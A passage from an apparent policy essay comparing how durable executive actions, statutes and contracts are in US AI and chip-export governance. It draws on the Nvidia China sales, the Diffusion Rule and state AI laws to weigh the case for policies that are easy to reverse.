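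Chip restrictions have also had lasting effects. Nvidia regained permission to sell the H20 but won back almost none of the Chinese market. By then Chinese buyers had an alternative that their government wanted them to use. Caixin Global's *US Eases Restrictions on Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China* (2026) reports that shares in Cambricon, a Chinese maker of AI chips, rose more than 500% between September 2024 and January 2026. According to Blockport's *Nvidia H200 Licenses Approved but Shipments Blocked by China*, DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to run on Huawei's processors for training and use.

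Foster's mechanism seems to have worked in China rather than the United States. American controls enriched Chinese firms that now benefit from keeping American chips out, and those firms would still have that interest if Washington withdrew the controls. It is uncertain how much of the shift to Chinese chips the controls caused, since Beijing had wanted its own chip industry well before 2022.

### Executive action, statute and contract

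The comparison below treats presidential orders, agency rules and licences as executive action. They differ in speed, but the executive branch can use all of them without anyone else's consent.

| | Executive action | Statute | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of making | Same day for a letter; months for a complex rule | Months to years, with a high chance of failure | Weeks to months of bargaining |
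| Speed of undoing | Same day for an order or non-enforcement; longer for the text | Months at least, unless the law expires | Days, if the government is willing to pay |
| Room for discretion | Wide: officials choose the standard and the exceptions | Whatever the text leaves to officials | Wide before signing, narrow for the terms afterwards |
| Who can enforce | The agency that may also abandon it | Agencies or state officials, and private parties if the law allows | The parties, usually for money |

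Executive action is the fastest instrument to make. The government blocked H20 sales with a letter on one day in April 2025. The GAIN AI Act passed the Senate but did not become law. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but its duties don't start until January 2027.

The advantage is smaller for complex rules. BIS needed more than ten months to turn Biden's order into a proposed regulation. An administration that begins such a rule late in its term may leave office before the rule is final.

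Statutes take longer to undo, but how much longer varies. The EU took 250 days to postpone part of its AI Act. Congress let the Defense Production Act's survey power lapse for six weeks without deciding to end it. A statutory power can be about as fragile as an executive order if it has a fixed expiry date or grants broad discretion.

Contracts were less stable than their reputation suggests, as the Pentagon's break with Anthropic and Intel's rewritten grant showed. In both cases the government wanted out of the agreement, and it could offer money or withhold future business.

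Officials who can grant exceptions to a control have less reason to repeal it, as with the China chip controls. A statute with no exceptions is harder to weaken, but its sponsors may have to accept an expiry date to get it passed. The proposed ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China would be guaranteed to last only 18 months.

Who enforces each instrument is perhaps the most neglected difference between them. Only BIS could enforce the Diffusion Rule, so enforcement ended when BIS stopped. A federal statute enforced by one agency would have much the same weakness, since courts seldom review a refusal to enforce. California's law is enforced by the state attorney general, whom voters elect separately from the governor and whom no president can dismiss. That independence gives the law protection that a federal law with the same wording might lack.

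### The case for easy reversal

Easy reversal has considerable advantages when a policy is a mistake, as critics considered the Diffusion Rule's quotas for friendly countries to be. Commerce could abandon the quotas two days before companies had to comply. If Congress had enacted them, governments and exporters might have lived with them for years while legislators argued about the remedy.

The ability to change rules quickly also helps those who want tighter controls. BIS set limits on chip exports in October 2022, and 375 days later it closed the gap that had let Nvidia sell the H800 in China. If those limits had been in a statute, closing the gap would have required a new act of Congress, and sales would have continued in the meantime. Any threshold based on chip performance or training operations will need revision as hardware and training methods improve.

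There is also a democratic argument for fast reversals. Lowande and Poznansky describe the familiar view that voters can see which president is responsible for an order, replace that president, and expect a quick change. Defenders of strong presidential control over agencies rely on this view. Trump had promised to repeal Biden's AI order, so voters got what he had offered them, whatever the order's merits.

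Lowande and Poznansky's own evidence weakens that argument, because a president elected to reverse a policy cannot always reverse its outcome. This matters more for chip exports than for reporting. A new order can restore the reporting duty for future models, but the H200 chips already in Chinese data centres will remain there even if a later president ends the sales.

Easy reversal also weakens policies that never change. Companies have reason to delay complying with a control they expect to disappear, and foreign buyers have reason to look elsewhere if they expect a lifted control to return.

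The democratic argument also depends on voters being able to see the reversals. Presidents sign orders in public, but licensing decisions are confidential by law, and the government kept its 2026 framework for testing frontier models private. The public learned how many chips Commerce had approved for China only when a House committee released six-month-old figures.
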